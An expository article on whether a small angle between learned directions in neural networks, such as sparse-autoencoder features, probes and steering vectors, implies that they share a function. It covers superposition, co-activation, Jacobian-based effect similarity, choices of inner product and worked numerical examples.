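# Does geometric closeness of learned directions imply shared function in a neural network?

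## Directions, dictionary features, and what "close" and "function" can mean

Interpretability researchers study what a trained neural network's internal values encode and how those values lead to its output. Much of their research concerns large language models, which predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) of a text. Researchers commonly describe a network in terms of directions, which are lines through the space of its internal values that they take to stand for a concept, such as sentiment, or a behaviour, such as refusing a request. They often take a small angle between two directions as a sign that the two have related functions. Whether this is right depends on how they measure the angle and what they mean by "function".

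### Activation space and the residual stream

When a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of *d* numbers, called its activations. This list is a point in the layer's activation space, which has *d* axes, one for each unit in the layer.

Many of the directions in the literature lie in the activation space of the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a running sum. It starts with a vector that encodes the current token. Each layer then multiplies the current sum by a matrix, computes something from the product and adds the result back. After the last layer, another matrix turns the sum into a score for each possible next token. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

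Because layers take in the stream only through matrices, its individual axes should have no special status. If you rotated every vector in the stream and rotated the matrices to match, the model would give the same outputs. However, Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that some coordinates do stand out in trained models, and tentatively attributes this to how Adam, a widely used training algorithm, rescales each dimension separately. The rotation argument still explains why researchers look for directions in the stream rather than meaningful single units. It also gives some reason to compare directions by angle, since rotation leaves angles unchanged.

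### Concepts as directions

The claim that networks encode concepts as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Its best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to words. The vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the hypothesis its usual modern form in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If an input contains features 1, 2 and so on with strengths $x_1, x_2, \dots$, the activation is the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$, where $W_i$ is the direction of feature *i*. A neuron in the next layer can then pick out a feature in a single step.

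A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks use this to hold more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement they named superposition. The features then interfere with each other, so when one is active, others appear slightly active too. The network can tolerate this as long as few features are active at once. Because some unrelated features will overlap a little for lack of space, a small overlap between two directions need not mean that their features are related.

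*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) shows theoretically that, in a simplified model of language, next-token prediction and gradient descent together favour such directions.

How much of a network the linear representation hypothesis covers remains open. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 16 papers using the phrase up to 2023 and 612 by December 2025, and found that they did not all mean the same thing by it. The strong form of the hypothesis says that every feature a network uses has a direction, which is false as stated because language models, for example, place the days of the week on a circle. The weak form says that some features do, which is hard to refute. Evidence for a direction also depends on which concept one looks for. In a network trained on moves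 of the board game Othello, linear classifiers could tell black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but "my" stones from "yours" with 99%.

### Where directions come from

Researchers obtain most of their directions in one of three ways. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small separate model that learns to rebuild activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, write its two halves, the encoder and the decoder, as

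$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $x$ is the activation and $f(x)$ is a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each position in that list is one dictionary feature. The encoder uses $\sigma$ to determine whether each feature is active and how strongly; in He and colleagues' version, $\sigma$ sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. The matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the feature's decoder direction, which the feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in proportion to its activity. Training minimises the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2$ plus a penalty on the number of active features. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), for example, uses a dictionary of 65,536 features for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, in an activation space of 4,096 dimensions.

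A dictionary feature thus has two sets of weights, but decoder similarity, the usual measure of closeness, uses only one of them. It compares what two features add and does not measure when they are active.

A probe is a separate classifier, usually linear, trained on labelled examples to predict from a model's activation vector *x* whether a concept is present. Its weight vector *w* serves as the concept's direction, and a larger $w^\top x$ means the concept is more likely to be present. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) describes the usual inference that a reasonably accurate probe suggests the model encodes the property. Lee and colleagues caution that this inference concerns only how the representation forms. Showing that later layers use the representation requires separate evidence.

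The mean-difference direction also needs labels but no training. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, define it as $\Delta\mu = \mu_1 - \mu_0$, the average activation on examples with the concept minus the average on examples without it. A good probe accounts for how widely the examples scatter around each average, which $\Delta\mu$ does not, so the two point in different directions.

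Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, add that a mean difference and a probe are different kinds of mathematical object, although a computer stores both as lists of *d* numbers. A mean difference is a displacement from one point to another, while a probe is a rule that turns a point into a score. Stretching an axis by a factor of three triples a displacement along it, but a probe's weight on that axis must shrink to a third to keep the scores the same. For example, if a mean difference and a probe are both (1, 1), their cosine is 1. Stretching the first axis changes them to (3, 1) and (1/3, 1), and their cosine falls to 0.6.

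### Cosine similarity and its size

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u^\top v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives its distribution for two random directions in $d$ dimensions, which is centred on zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. In 4,096 dimensions the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, and the average absolute cosine is about 0.012. A cosine of 0.3, which would count as low in two or three dimensions, is then about 19 standard deviations above the mean for random directions.

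The squared cosine between two unit vectors is the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other. For a cosine of 0.3, that share is 9%, and the remaining 91% is orthogonal to the other vector.

| Cosine | Angle | Squared length shared | Standard deviations from zero (4,096 dimensions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 89° | 0.01% | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 84° | 1% | 6 |
| 0.3 | 73° | 9% | 19 |
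| 0.7 | 46° | 49% | 45 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 81% | 58 |

Two directions can therefore have a cosine far too large to be due to chance and still be mostly different. Lee and colleagues point out that even random concepts are almost perpendicular in so many dimensions, so a low cosine is less informative than it seems.

The cosine expected by chance depends on how the directions are chosen and how they are spread over the space. The closest of 65,535 random directions to a given direction should have a cosine of about 0.07 with it, higher than a single direction picked at random would. Elhage and colleagues found in the 2021 paper that token embeddings in large models concentrate in a relatively small fraction of the dimensions. If a set of directions kept to 100 dimensions out of 4,096, the average absolute cosine between unrelated ones would be about 0.08, more than six times the average for directions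 spread evenly over all 4,096.

The method used to extract the directions matters even more. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for four values, including social justice, from one Llama model using 1,255 questions about climate. Directions built by contrasting activations, as a mean difference does, had cosines of 0.70 to 0.85 with one another. Probes for the same four values had cosines below 0.20 with one another, and cosines between the probes and the mean-difference directions were only 0.01 to 0.09. Whether social justice is "close" to another value in this model therefore depends on the method used.

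Yao and colleagues raise the more basic objection that measuring an angle requires an inner product, which the linear representation hypothesis does not specify. The stretch described above turns the perpendicular displacements (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (3, 1) and (3, −1), whose cosine is 0.8. Inside an attention head, the component that moves information between tokens, stretching one set of vectors and shrinking its counterpart can leave the model's outputs unchanged, so cosines measured there are not properties of what the model computes. The same operation leaves the residual stream unchanged, so the objection does not apply to cosines measured in that space.

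### Four meanings of shared function

"Function" is less precise than "close". In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) note that researchers match dictionary features by decoder direction, activation pattern, effect on the output or verbal explanation, and that these criteria can give conflicting results. Excluding decoder direction, which is the geometry in question, and adding a feature's role inside the network leaves four meanings of shared function.

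Suvorikova and colleagues measure co-activation, the extent to which two features are active on the same inputs, as the average product of the two activities, scaled to run from 0 (never active together) to 1 (always active together, in fixed proportion). They prove that co-activation is logically independent of the angle between the features' decoder directions, since two features can have identical directions and never be active on the same input, and two perpendicular features can always be active together.

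Two features may have the same effect on the output. Effect similarity measures this by comparing how the model's next-token scores change when one removes or adds each feature. It depends on the angle between the features' directions, on how later layers change that angle, and on co-activation.

Two features may also play the same role in an internal computation, and that role may not correspond to any particular word. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives the example of features that direct attention. When active, such a feature can change which earlier tokens the model draws on at a given position, or make later positions more likely to draw on the feature's own position, without matching any recognisable token on the input or output side.

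Finally, two features may share a human-readable label, such as "mentions of bridges". People or language models often write these labels from the texts on which a feature is most active. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instead generates them from the decoder direction. A label based on active texts summarises when a feature is active, so two features with the same label may still affect the output differently.

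### Ablation and steering

Only an intervention can establish an effect. Ablation removes a feature and measures what changes. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) does this by subtracting the contributions of a chosen set of features *S* from the residual stream at every token:

$$x' = x - \sum_{j \in S} f_j(x)\,d_j,$$

where $d_j$ is the decoder direction of feature *j*. Steering goes the other way and adds a direction while the model runs, $x' = x + \alpha d$, with $\alpha$ setting the strength. He and colleagues, for example, picked out features that were active on the words of a refusal, and by adding them made Qwen3 models more likely to refuse. A hard enough push in any direction will disturb a model, so a fair comparison has to hold the disturbance constant. Sadeghi and Becker do so by comparing directions at strengths that alter the model's predictions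 on neutral sentences by the same amount.

A learned direction can closely match a true feature geometrically without having the expected effect on the network. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes tests on a toy network whose true features are known. The tests match learned directions to these features by absolute cosine, which ignores sign. One learned direction counted as a match even though it pointed almost opposite to its true feature, with a weight of −0.82. Steering along it had a measured effect of exactly zero, because it pushed in the negative direction and the network's output stage cuts off negative values.

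Effects also vary with context. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that the same steering can have the intended effect on some inputs and the opposite effect on others. The similarity between two directions' effects is therefore an average over some set of texts, and it may differ on another set.

### The inference and its appeal

Two claims link closeness to shared function, and one can be true without the other. The first is that close directions have similar functions. If it is false, a search among a known feature's nearest neighbours will return false alarms. The second is the converse, that directions with similar functions are close. The search will miss features that matter if this is false, and the list of neighbours won't show that they are missing.

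Cosine similarity is appealing largely because it takes little compute. A dictionary of 65,536 features contains about 2.1 billion pairs, and one matrix multiplication gives the cosine of every pair without running the model on any text. Effect similarity requires running the model again for each feature, over many inputs. Anyone can calculate the cosines for public dictionaries such as Gemma Scope 2, Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope. Weights also do not depend on a choice of test prompts. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* uses the weights to identify which tokens switch a feature on and which next tokens it promotes.

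However, because many features share the residual stream, a large weight can connect two components that never interact on real data, wrongly suggesting a functional link. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability papers, discusses these weights, called interference weights. The cosine between two decoder directions can mislead in a similar way because it doesn't measure which features occur together.

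## How a network turns an angle into an effect

Suvorikova and colleagues give a formula for effect similarity in terms of decoder directions, later layers and co-activation. In the simplest case, effect similarity is the product of two numbers, neither of which is decoder similarity.

### The formula

Let $x$ be the activation that an SAE reads, and let $G$ be the function by which the later layers turn $x$ into a score for each possible next token. Ablating feature $j$ subtracts its contribution $f_j(x)\,d_j$, where $f_j(x)$ is its strength and $d_j$ has length 1, and changes the scores by

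$$e_j(x) = G\big(x - f_j(x)\,d_j\big) - G(x).$$

Writing $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over a chosen set of texts, the three measures of similarity between features 1 and 2 are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{decoder similarity} &= d_1^\top d_2,\\[4pt]
\text{co-activation} &= \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_1 f_2]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_1^2]\;\mathbb{E}[f_2^2]}},\\[4pt]
\text{effect similarity} &= \frac{\mathbb{E}[e_1^\top e_2]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert e_1\rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert e_2\rVert^2}}.
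\end{aligned}
$$

All three measures are cosines. Decoder similarity compares two lists of weights, co-activation compares two records of activity over all the texts, and effect similarity compares two records of output changes.

To connect them, Suvorikova and colleagues replace $G$ with its Jacobian $J$, a matrix with one row for each score and one column for each axis of activation space. A small change $\delta$ in the activation changes the scores by about $J\delta$, so ablating feature $j$ changes them by about $-f_j(x)\,J d_j$. Suppose that $J$ is the same for every input. Then the top of the effect-similarity fraction becomes $\mathbb{E}[f_1f_2]\,(Jd_1)^\top(Jd_2)$. The strengths and the directions separate, and the same happens underneath. The result is

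$$\text{effect similarity} \approx \underbrace{\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_1 f_2]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_1^2]\,\mathbb{E}[f_2^2]}}}_{\text{co-activation}} \times \underbrace{\frac{(Jd_1)^\top (Jd_2)}{\lVert Jd_1\rVert\,\lVert Jd_2\rVert}}_{\text{cosine between } Jd_1 \text{ and } Jd_2}.$$

The second factor equals decoder similarity if $J$ preserves angles, as a rotation does. Otherwise it can be larger, smaller or of the opposite sign.

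Since no cosine exceeds 1, effect similarity in this case cannot exceed co-activation in size. Two features that are never active together have an effect similarity of zero even if their decoder directions are identical. Steering adds both directions on the same inputs, at a strength the researcher sets, so co-activation drops out and effect similarity depends only on the cosine between $Jd_1$ and $Jd_2$. A pair of features can therefore look unrelated in an ablation experiment but interchangeable in a steering experiment.

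### Why direction and co-activation vary independently

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder similarity and co-activation are independent, using two constructions. In the first, the activation is always a positive multiple $z$ of a single direction. An SAE can assign that direction to two features, one active when $z$ is at most 2 and the other when $z$ is larger, so decoder similarity is 1 and co-activation is 0. In the second, the activation is always $z(g_1 + g_2)$, with $g_1$ and $g_2$ perpendicular. Two features with directions $g_1$ and $g_2$ can then both always be active with strength $z$, so decoder similarity is 0 and co-activation is 1.

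Both SAEs reconstruct the activations exactly, so reconstruction error cannot rule out either. A penalty on the number of active features would count against only the second, because one feature along $g_1 + g_2$ could replace two. The first never has more than one feature active at a time.

### A worked example

Take a layer with three axes and an output of two scores, with

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 10 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

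A step along the second axis has 100 times the effect of an equal step along the first, and a step along the third has no effect. The vectors (1, 0.1, 0) and (1, −0.1, 0) differ slightly, and only along the second axis, so their cosine is 0.99/1.01, or about 0.98. Multiplying by $J$ gives the effects (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), whose cosine is about −0.98, because $J$ amplifies the second component until it makes up nearly all of each output.

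The vectors (0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, −1) are perpendicular but have the same effect, (0, 10), because they differ only along the third axis. The table includes two more pairs, with each result multiplied by a co-activation of 0.2.

| Pair of directions | Cosine between them | Cosine between their effects | Effect similarity at co-activation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1, 0) and (1, −0.1, 0) | 0.98 | −0.98 | −0.196 |
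| (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0.2) | 0.98 | 1 | 0.2 |
| (0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| (0, 0.1, 1) and (0, 0.1, −1) | −0.98 | 1 | 0.2 |

The top two pairs have the same decoder similarity but nearly opposite effects. A co-activation of 0.2 shrinks every effect similarity to at most 0.2, so even pairs whose effects per unit of activity are identical get low scores.

Suvorikova and colleagues prove the general version of the result in the top row. Two directions can be arbitrarily close to parallel and still have exactly opposite effects if they share a large component that $J$ maps to zero and differ in a small component that $J$ does not map to zero.

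### Directions without a first-order effect

The third axis of the example is the null space of $J$. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) uses null spaces to argue that no experiment on a model's outputs can single out one steering direction. If $Jv_0 = 0$, then $J(v + v_0) = Jv$, so adding $v_0$ or any multiple of it to a steering vector $v$ leaves the first-order output unchanged. The dimension of the null space is the dimension of the activation space minus the rank of $J$, which is the number of independent ways the output can respond. If the null space has at least one dimension, infinitely many directions have the same first-order effect as $v$, and the cosine between two of them can be close to −1, as in the last row of the table.

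It is less clear how far this applies to a language model. A model has more possible next tokens than axes in its activation space, so the shape of $J$ does not guarantee a null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on $J$ having an effective rank lower than the number of axes, so that many directions have an effect too small to matter. $J$ also differs between prompts, so a direction in the null space for one prompt may have a large effect on another. Two vectors are interchangeable everywhere only if their difference lies in or near the null space for every prompt. The argument is also a first-order approximation, and its error grows with the square of the steering strength. However, Venkatesh and Kurapath also report experiments in which geometrically different vectors changed behaviour about equally.

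### When the Jacobian depends on the input

In a real network, $J$ changes from input to input, so the formula no longer splits into two factors. Suvorikova and colleagues show that effect similarity then has a different upper bound, a version of co-activation that weights each input by the size of the two features' effects on that input.

This ceiling can be much higher than ordinary co-activation. Suppose each of two features is active on 10% of inputs, always with the same strength, and both are active on 2%. Their co-activation is 0.2. If the later layers amplify both directions ten times as much on the shared inputs as elsewhere, the weighted co-activation is 2/2.08, or 0.96. Two features that are rarely active together could then have nearly identical effects overall, because the shared inputs account for most of each feature's total effect. Averaging can also hide a relationship. If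 two features have identical effects on half of their shared inputs and opposite effects of the same size on the other half, their effect similarity is zero.

Ablation adds another complication, because removing a whole feature is not a small change. The error in the first-order formula grows with the square of the feature's strength and with the curvature of $G$, which is how fast the Jacobian changes along the path from the original activation to the ablated one. Suvorikova and colleagues bound this error and use a one-dimensional example to show why the curvature must be checked along the whole path. If $G(z) = z + Kz^3$ and the activation is 0, the slope there is 1 and the curvature is 0. The first-order formula then gives a change in output of −1 when 1 is subtracted from the activation, but the actual change is −1 − $K$, where $K$ can be any number.

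The experiments use four small language models and compare co-activation between SAEs. They do not measure effects, so they do not show how well the product formula predicts effect similarity in a trained model.

### What a small angle does guarantee

Closeness is not worthless, because a matrix can stretch a difference only so far. For two vectors of length 1 with cosine $c$, the squared distance between them is $2 - 2c$, an identity that Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, uses to show that cosine and ordinary distance rank neighbours identically. Call the factor by which $J$ lengthens a direction its gain, and let $\sigma_{\max}$ be the largest gain of any direction. Then

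$$\lVert Jd_1 - Jd_2\rVert \;\le\; \sigma_{\max}\sqrt{2-2c}.$$

If two directions of length 1 have a cosine of 0.98, the distance between them is 0.2, so their effects differ by at most a fifth of the largest effect any direction of that length could have. At a cosine of 0.7, the distance is 0.77, and the effects can differ by more than three quarters of that maximum.

The bound is useful only if the features' own effects are large compared with it. In the worked example, the largest gain is 10, so the effects of two directions at cosine 0.98 may differ by as much as 1.99. The directions (1, 0.1, 0) and (1, −0.1, 0), scaled to length 1, reach this limit. Each has an effect of size 1, and the two effects differ by 1.99, which makes them almost opposite.

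Dividing the bound by the size of the first feature's effect gives a ratio $r$. If $r$ is below 1, the cosine between the two effects is at least $\sqrt{1-r^2}$.

| Decoder similarity | Distance | Guaranteed effect cosine if the feature's gain is the largest | …half the largest | …a fifth of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.92 | none |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.45 | none |
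| 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.63 | none | none |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | none | none | none |

At cosines of 0.5 or less, this bound does not even guarantee that two effects point the same way. It can support a claim that two nearly identical directions with strong effects, such as copies of one feature in two separately trained SAEs, do the same thing. It is little help in comparing the effects of neighbours at 0.3 or 0.7, however unlikely such cosines would be by chance.

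Unlike the product formula, the bound also holds for nonlinear networks. If the gain is at most $\sigma_{\max}$ everywhere between the two steered activations, adding $\alpha d_1$ and adding $\alpha d_2$ give outputs that differ by at most $\alpha\,\sigma_{\max}\sqrt{2-2c}$. However, the bound applies only to directions added at equal strength on the same input, so it gives no information about features that are active on different inputs.

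### Choosing an inner product

The cosine between $Jd_1$ and $Jd_2$ is also the cosine between $d_1$ and $d_2$ under the inner product $u^\top J^\top J v$ instead of the usual $u^\top v$. How close two directions are always depends on the choice of inner product, and researchers have proposed several. In the table, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations, $\gamma$ stands for the vectors the output layer uses to score tokens, and $\lambda$ is the activation that reaches that layer.

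| Inner product | Formula | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | $u^\top v$ | Equal steps along any axis matter equally | Needs no data, but a few large coordinates can dominate |
| Whitened | $u^\top \Sigma^{-1} v$ | A step matters more if activations rarely vary that way | Needs a sample of activations, and magnifies directions that barely vary |
| Causal | $u^\top \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} v$ | Concepts that can vary separately are perpendicular | Applies to token vectors at the output layer, and leaves some scales to choice |
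| Output scores | $u^\top J^\top J v$ | A step matters by how much it changes the scores | Needs a Jacobian for each input |
| Output probabilities | $u^\top \mathrm{Cov}[\gamma \mid \lambda]\, v$ | A step matters by how much it changes the probabilities | Differs for every context, and applies to the output layer |

All of these measure straight steps, and where activations lie along a curve, distance along the curve is a further option.

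The ordinary (Euclidean) cosine between two activations can be high just because they share a few large coordinates. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) splits the cosine between two tokens' activations into a contribution from each dimension, and finds that a few "rogue" dimensions dominate it for any two tokens. For example, suppose activations have 768 coordinates, one of which is 30 for every token while the rest are unrelated numbers of about size 1. Any two tokens then have a cosine of about 900/1,667, or 0.54, with nothing else in common. Subtracting the average activation removes this shared part, and so does taking the difference between two mean activations.

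A deeper problem is that training can leave the cosines between learned vectors arbitrary. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows this for recommender systems that learn a vector for each user and each item, and predict a user's interest in an item from the inner product of the two. Multiplying the first coordinate of every user vector by 10 and dividing the first coordinate of every item vector by 10 leaves every prediction the same but changes the cosines between items. One common training objective penalises only the combined predictions, so such rescalings do not affect its value. In the extreme case, one of them makes every item vector perpendicular to every other. A second objective penalises the user and item vectors separately, which fixes the scale, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether the resulting cosines are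 the most meaningful ones. They prove their results for linear models and expect, but do not prove, similar problems in deep networks.

Bouhsine replies that the training objective is at fault. If training holds every item vector to length 1, rescaling the vectors would break that constraint, so they can no longer be rescaled freely, except in special cases. Scaling them to length 1 after training does not help, because the arbitrary scale has already changed their directions.

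Stretching an axis of the activation space changes the squared error that an SAE minimises, so the SAE lacks the freedom to rescale axes that Steck and colleagues describe. Yao and colleagues show that only rotations, reflections and shifts leave that error unchanged for every input. The SAE therefore keeps the scale that the model gave each axis, which leaves open whether the model's own scale is arbitrary.

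Inside attention heads, the angles between vectors can change without changing the function the network computes, as the stretching argument in the previous section shows. KeyDiff saves memory by discarding stored tokens according to the cosines between their "key" vectors, so it can discard different tokens for two sets of weights that compute exactly the same function. Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of weights, whose angles are facts about that model, but they add that anyone who draws a more general conclusion has to show that the angles stay the same across training runs.

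Whitening rescales activation space so that activations vary equally in every direction. This keeps large coordinates from dominating, but the rescaling depends only on how activations vary, not on how later layers respond to them. Suppose activations in the worked example varied much more along the second axis than along the first. Whitening would shrink the second axis relative to the first, so (1, 0.1, 0) and (1, −0.1, 0) would look even closer, although their effects are nearly opposite.

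The covariance does matter for detection. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) proves that a classifier perpendicular to a concept's direction can still give predictions that depend statistically on the concept. If activations along two perpendicular axes have a correlation of 0.9, a probe on one axis can predict most of the variance along the other.

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) look for a "causal" inner product, one that respects meaning. A language model scores a token $y$ by the inner product $\lambda^\top\gamma(y)$ of the context vector $\lambda$ and the token's vector $\gamma(y)$, then turns the scores into probabilities with softmax. Multiplying every $\gamma$ by an invertible matrix $A$ and every $\lambda$ by $A^{-\top}$ leaves the probabilities unchanged. Training depends on these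 vectors only through the probabilities, so it does not determine an inner product.

Park, Choe and Veitch therefore add the principle that concepts that can vary separately should have perpendicular directions. English-to-French and male-to-female are two such concepts, since either can change without the other, as in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". They also assume that, for a token drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing one such concept gives no information about the other. Together these conditions narrow the choice to a family of inner products with one free scale per dimension. They have no principle for setting the scales and set them all to 1, which gives the formula in the table.

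They tested the inner product on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. The directions for most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, but those for related concepts, such as the verb forms, overlapped. The inner product also converts a direction between token vectors into a steering direction. Adding the converted male-to-female direction made "queen" more likely relative to "king" without changing the likelihood of "King" relative to "king".

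The steering result is the stronger evidence, because the near-perpendicular pairs might arise without any learning. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that, after whitening, random untrained token vectors show the same geometry as trained ones. Some of the overlap between related concepts could also come from how the differences are computed. For example, "walks" minus "walk" and "walking" minus "walk" both use the vector for "walk". If the three token vectors were perpendicular and equally long, the two differences would have a cosine of 0.5 whatever the words meant.

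Some theory also supports the Euclidean choice. Jiang and colleagues show that, in their simplified model of language, gradient descent can favour solutions in which independent concepts are almost perpendicular in the Euclidean sense, even though the training objective does not require it.

**Output scores.** The inner product $J^\top J$ does not depend on the choice of coordinates for the activation space. A change of coordinates that turns $d$ into $Ad$ also turns $J$ into $JA^{-1}$, so the effect $Jd$ stays the same, and so does the cosine between two effects.

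Comparing directions with $J^\top J$ still involves an arbitrary choice, now in how to measure the output. Adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, but $J^\top J$ counts it as an effect. Suppose one direction raises the scores of two tokens by 11 and 10, and another raises them by 10 and 11. The cosine between these effects is 0.995. If we subtract the average rise from each effect, the cosine becomes −1, because one direction favours the first token and the other favours the second.

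With that subtraction, the inner product for steering directions at the output layer is proportional to $u^\top \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)\,v$, which is what the causal inner product becomes when we convert token directions into steering directions. The causal inner product can therefore be read as comparing effects on scores, with every token in the vocabulary counting equally, however improbable it is in context.

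**Output probabilities.** Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, weight tokens by their current probability instead. They treat two activations as close if they lead to similar output distributions, and measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a small step $\delta$, this divergence is about $\tfrac12\,\delta^\top \mathrm{Cov}[\gamma\mid\lambda]\,\delta$, where the covariance is over tokens drawn from the model's prediction.

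This inner product changes with every context. If the model assigns high probability only to "father" and "uncle", the covariance captures little beyond the difference between those two words. A small step from male to female then has almost no effect on the probabilities, but it would have a large effect in a context where "father" and "mother" were both likely. Because predictions often concentrate on a few tokens, the covariance frequently has a large null space. The researchers add a small multiple of the Euclidean inner product to make their calculations possible.

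They tested the approach by steering Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google, with the same directions under both geometries. In one sentence that called for a verb such as "maintain", steering towards the third person with the ordinary geometry gave much of the probability to the unrelated word "to" at intermediate strengths. Steering with the probability-based geometry moved the probability from "maintain" to "maintains". They measured all of this at the output layer and left for future work how its geometry relates to that of the intermediate layers, where researchers more often steer.

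## Why learned directions end up near each other

Two directions can end up close for reasons that have little to do with how later layers use them. The network may have too few dimensions to keep them apart, its training texts may mention the two concepts together, or a sparse autoencoder (SAE) may have split one feature into several. All of these can produce a high cosine similarity, but only some give a reason to expect a shared function.

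### Too many features for the space

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in toy networks that squeeze a list of feature strengths $f$ into fewer dimensions and then rebuild the list. If $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, the rebuilt strength is

$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j\neq i} (w_i^\top w_j)\,f_j + b_i\Big).$$

The first term is the signal, and the sum is the interference. Every other active feature adds to the interference in proportion to its inner product with $w_i$. ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so a slightly negative bias $b_i$ can remove small amounts of interference.

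If the features are unrelated, interference is only noise, and the best arrangement spreads the directions out. Elhage and colleagues gave a toy network five features and two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network represented only two of them, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it represented all five, as a regular pentagon. Each direction in the pentagon has a cosine of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. The features were independent, so these cosines result only from fitting five directions into two dimensions.

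Features that are never active together can overlap with especially little interference. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) explains this by distinguishing interference when only one feature is active from interference when both are. Suppose two independent features are each active on 1% of inputs. Exactly one of them is active on about 2% of inputs, and both are active on only 0.01%. Toy networks learn directions that overlap much more for features active at different times than for features active together. Two set phrases that can never occur at the same place in a text are therefore good candidates for overlapping directions. Where possible, the networks that Elhage and colleagues trained put such features in opposite directions, because ReLU then removes the interference completely, but each direction has only one opposite.

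Which unrelated features end up close also varies between networks. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares the tables of cosines in ten toy networks for each of several kinds of data. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the tables of two networks had an average correlation of 0.17 when the inputs were uncorrelated and 0.80 when correlations ran through all the inputs. A lack of room thus gives no reason to expect shared function, and retraining the network will mostly remove the closeness it causes. Correlations in the data have a more lasting effect. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) calls overlap from a lack of room incidental interference and overlap from correlated data structural interference.

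### Features that occur together

Toy networks don't always put correlated features close together. When Elhage and colleagues trained one on two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions, the directions within each set came out nearly perpendicular. Correlated features lay side by side only when the network had too few dimensions to keep them perpendicular. When it could not represent two features separately, it merged them into a single direction, $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$.

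*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier maps of SAE features showed neighbourhoods of related features, unlike the nearly perpendicular directions of the toy networks. In some language models, the months of the year also lie on a circle in calendar order.

This has led to a dispute over whether superposition can explain the geometry of SAE features. If features overlapped only because the network had too few dimensions, it would not matter which feature went where, and any set of nearly perpendicular directions would work as well as the learned one. Critics argue that the neighbourhoods and circles show that the placement does matter. One reply is that the toy networks lacked realistic correlations between features, and that these correlations might be enough to explain where the directions go.

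Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, tested this idea on real text. They took blocks of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and recorded which of 10,000 common words each block contained. They trained a toy network of the same design to compress and rebuild these records. The words clustered by meaning, and the months formed a circle.

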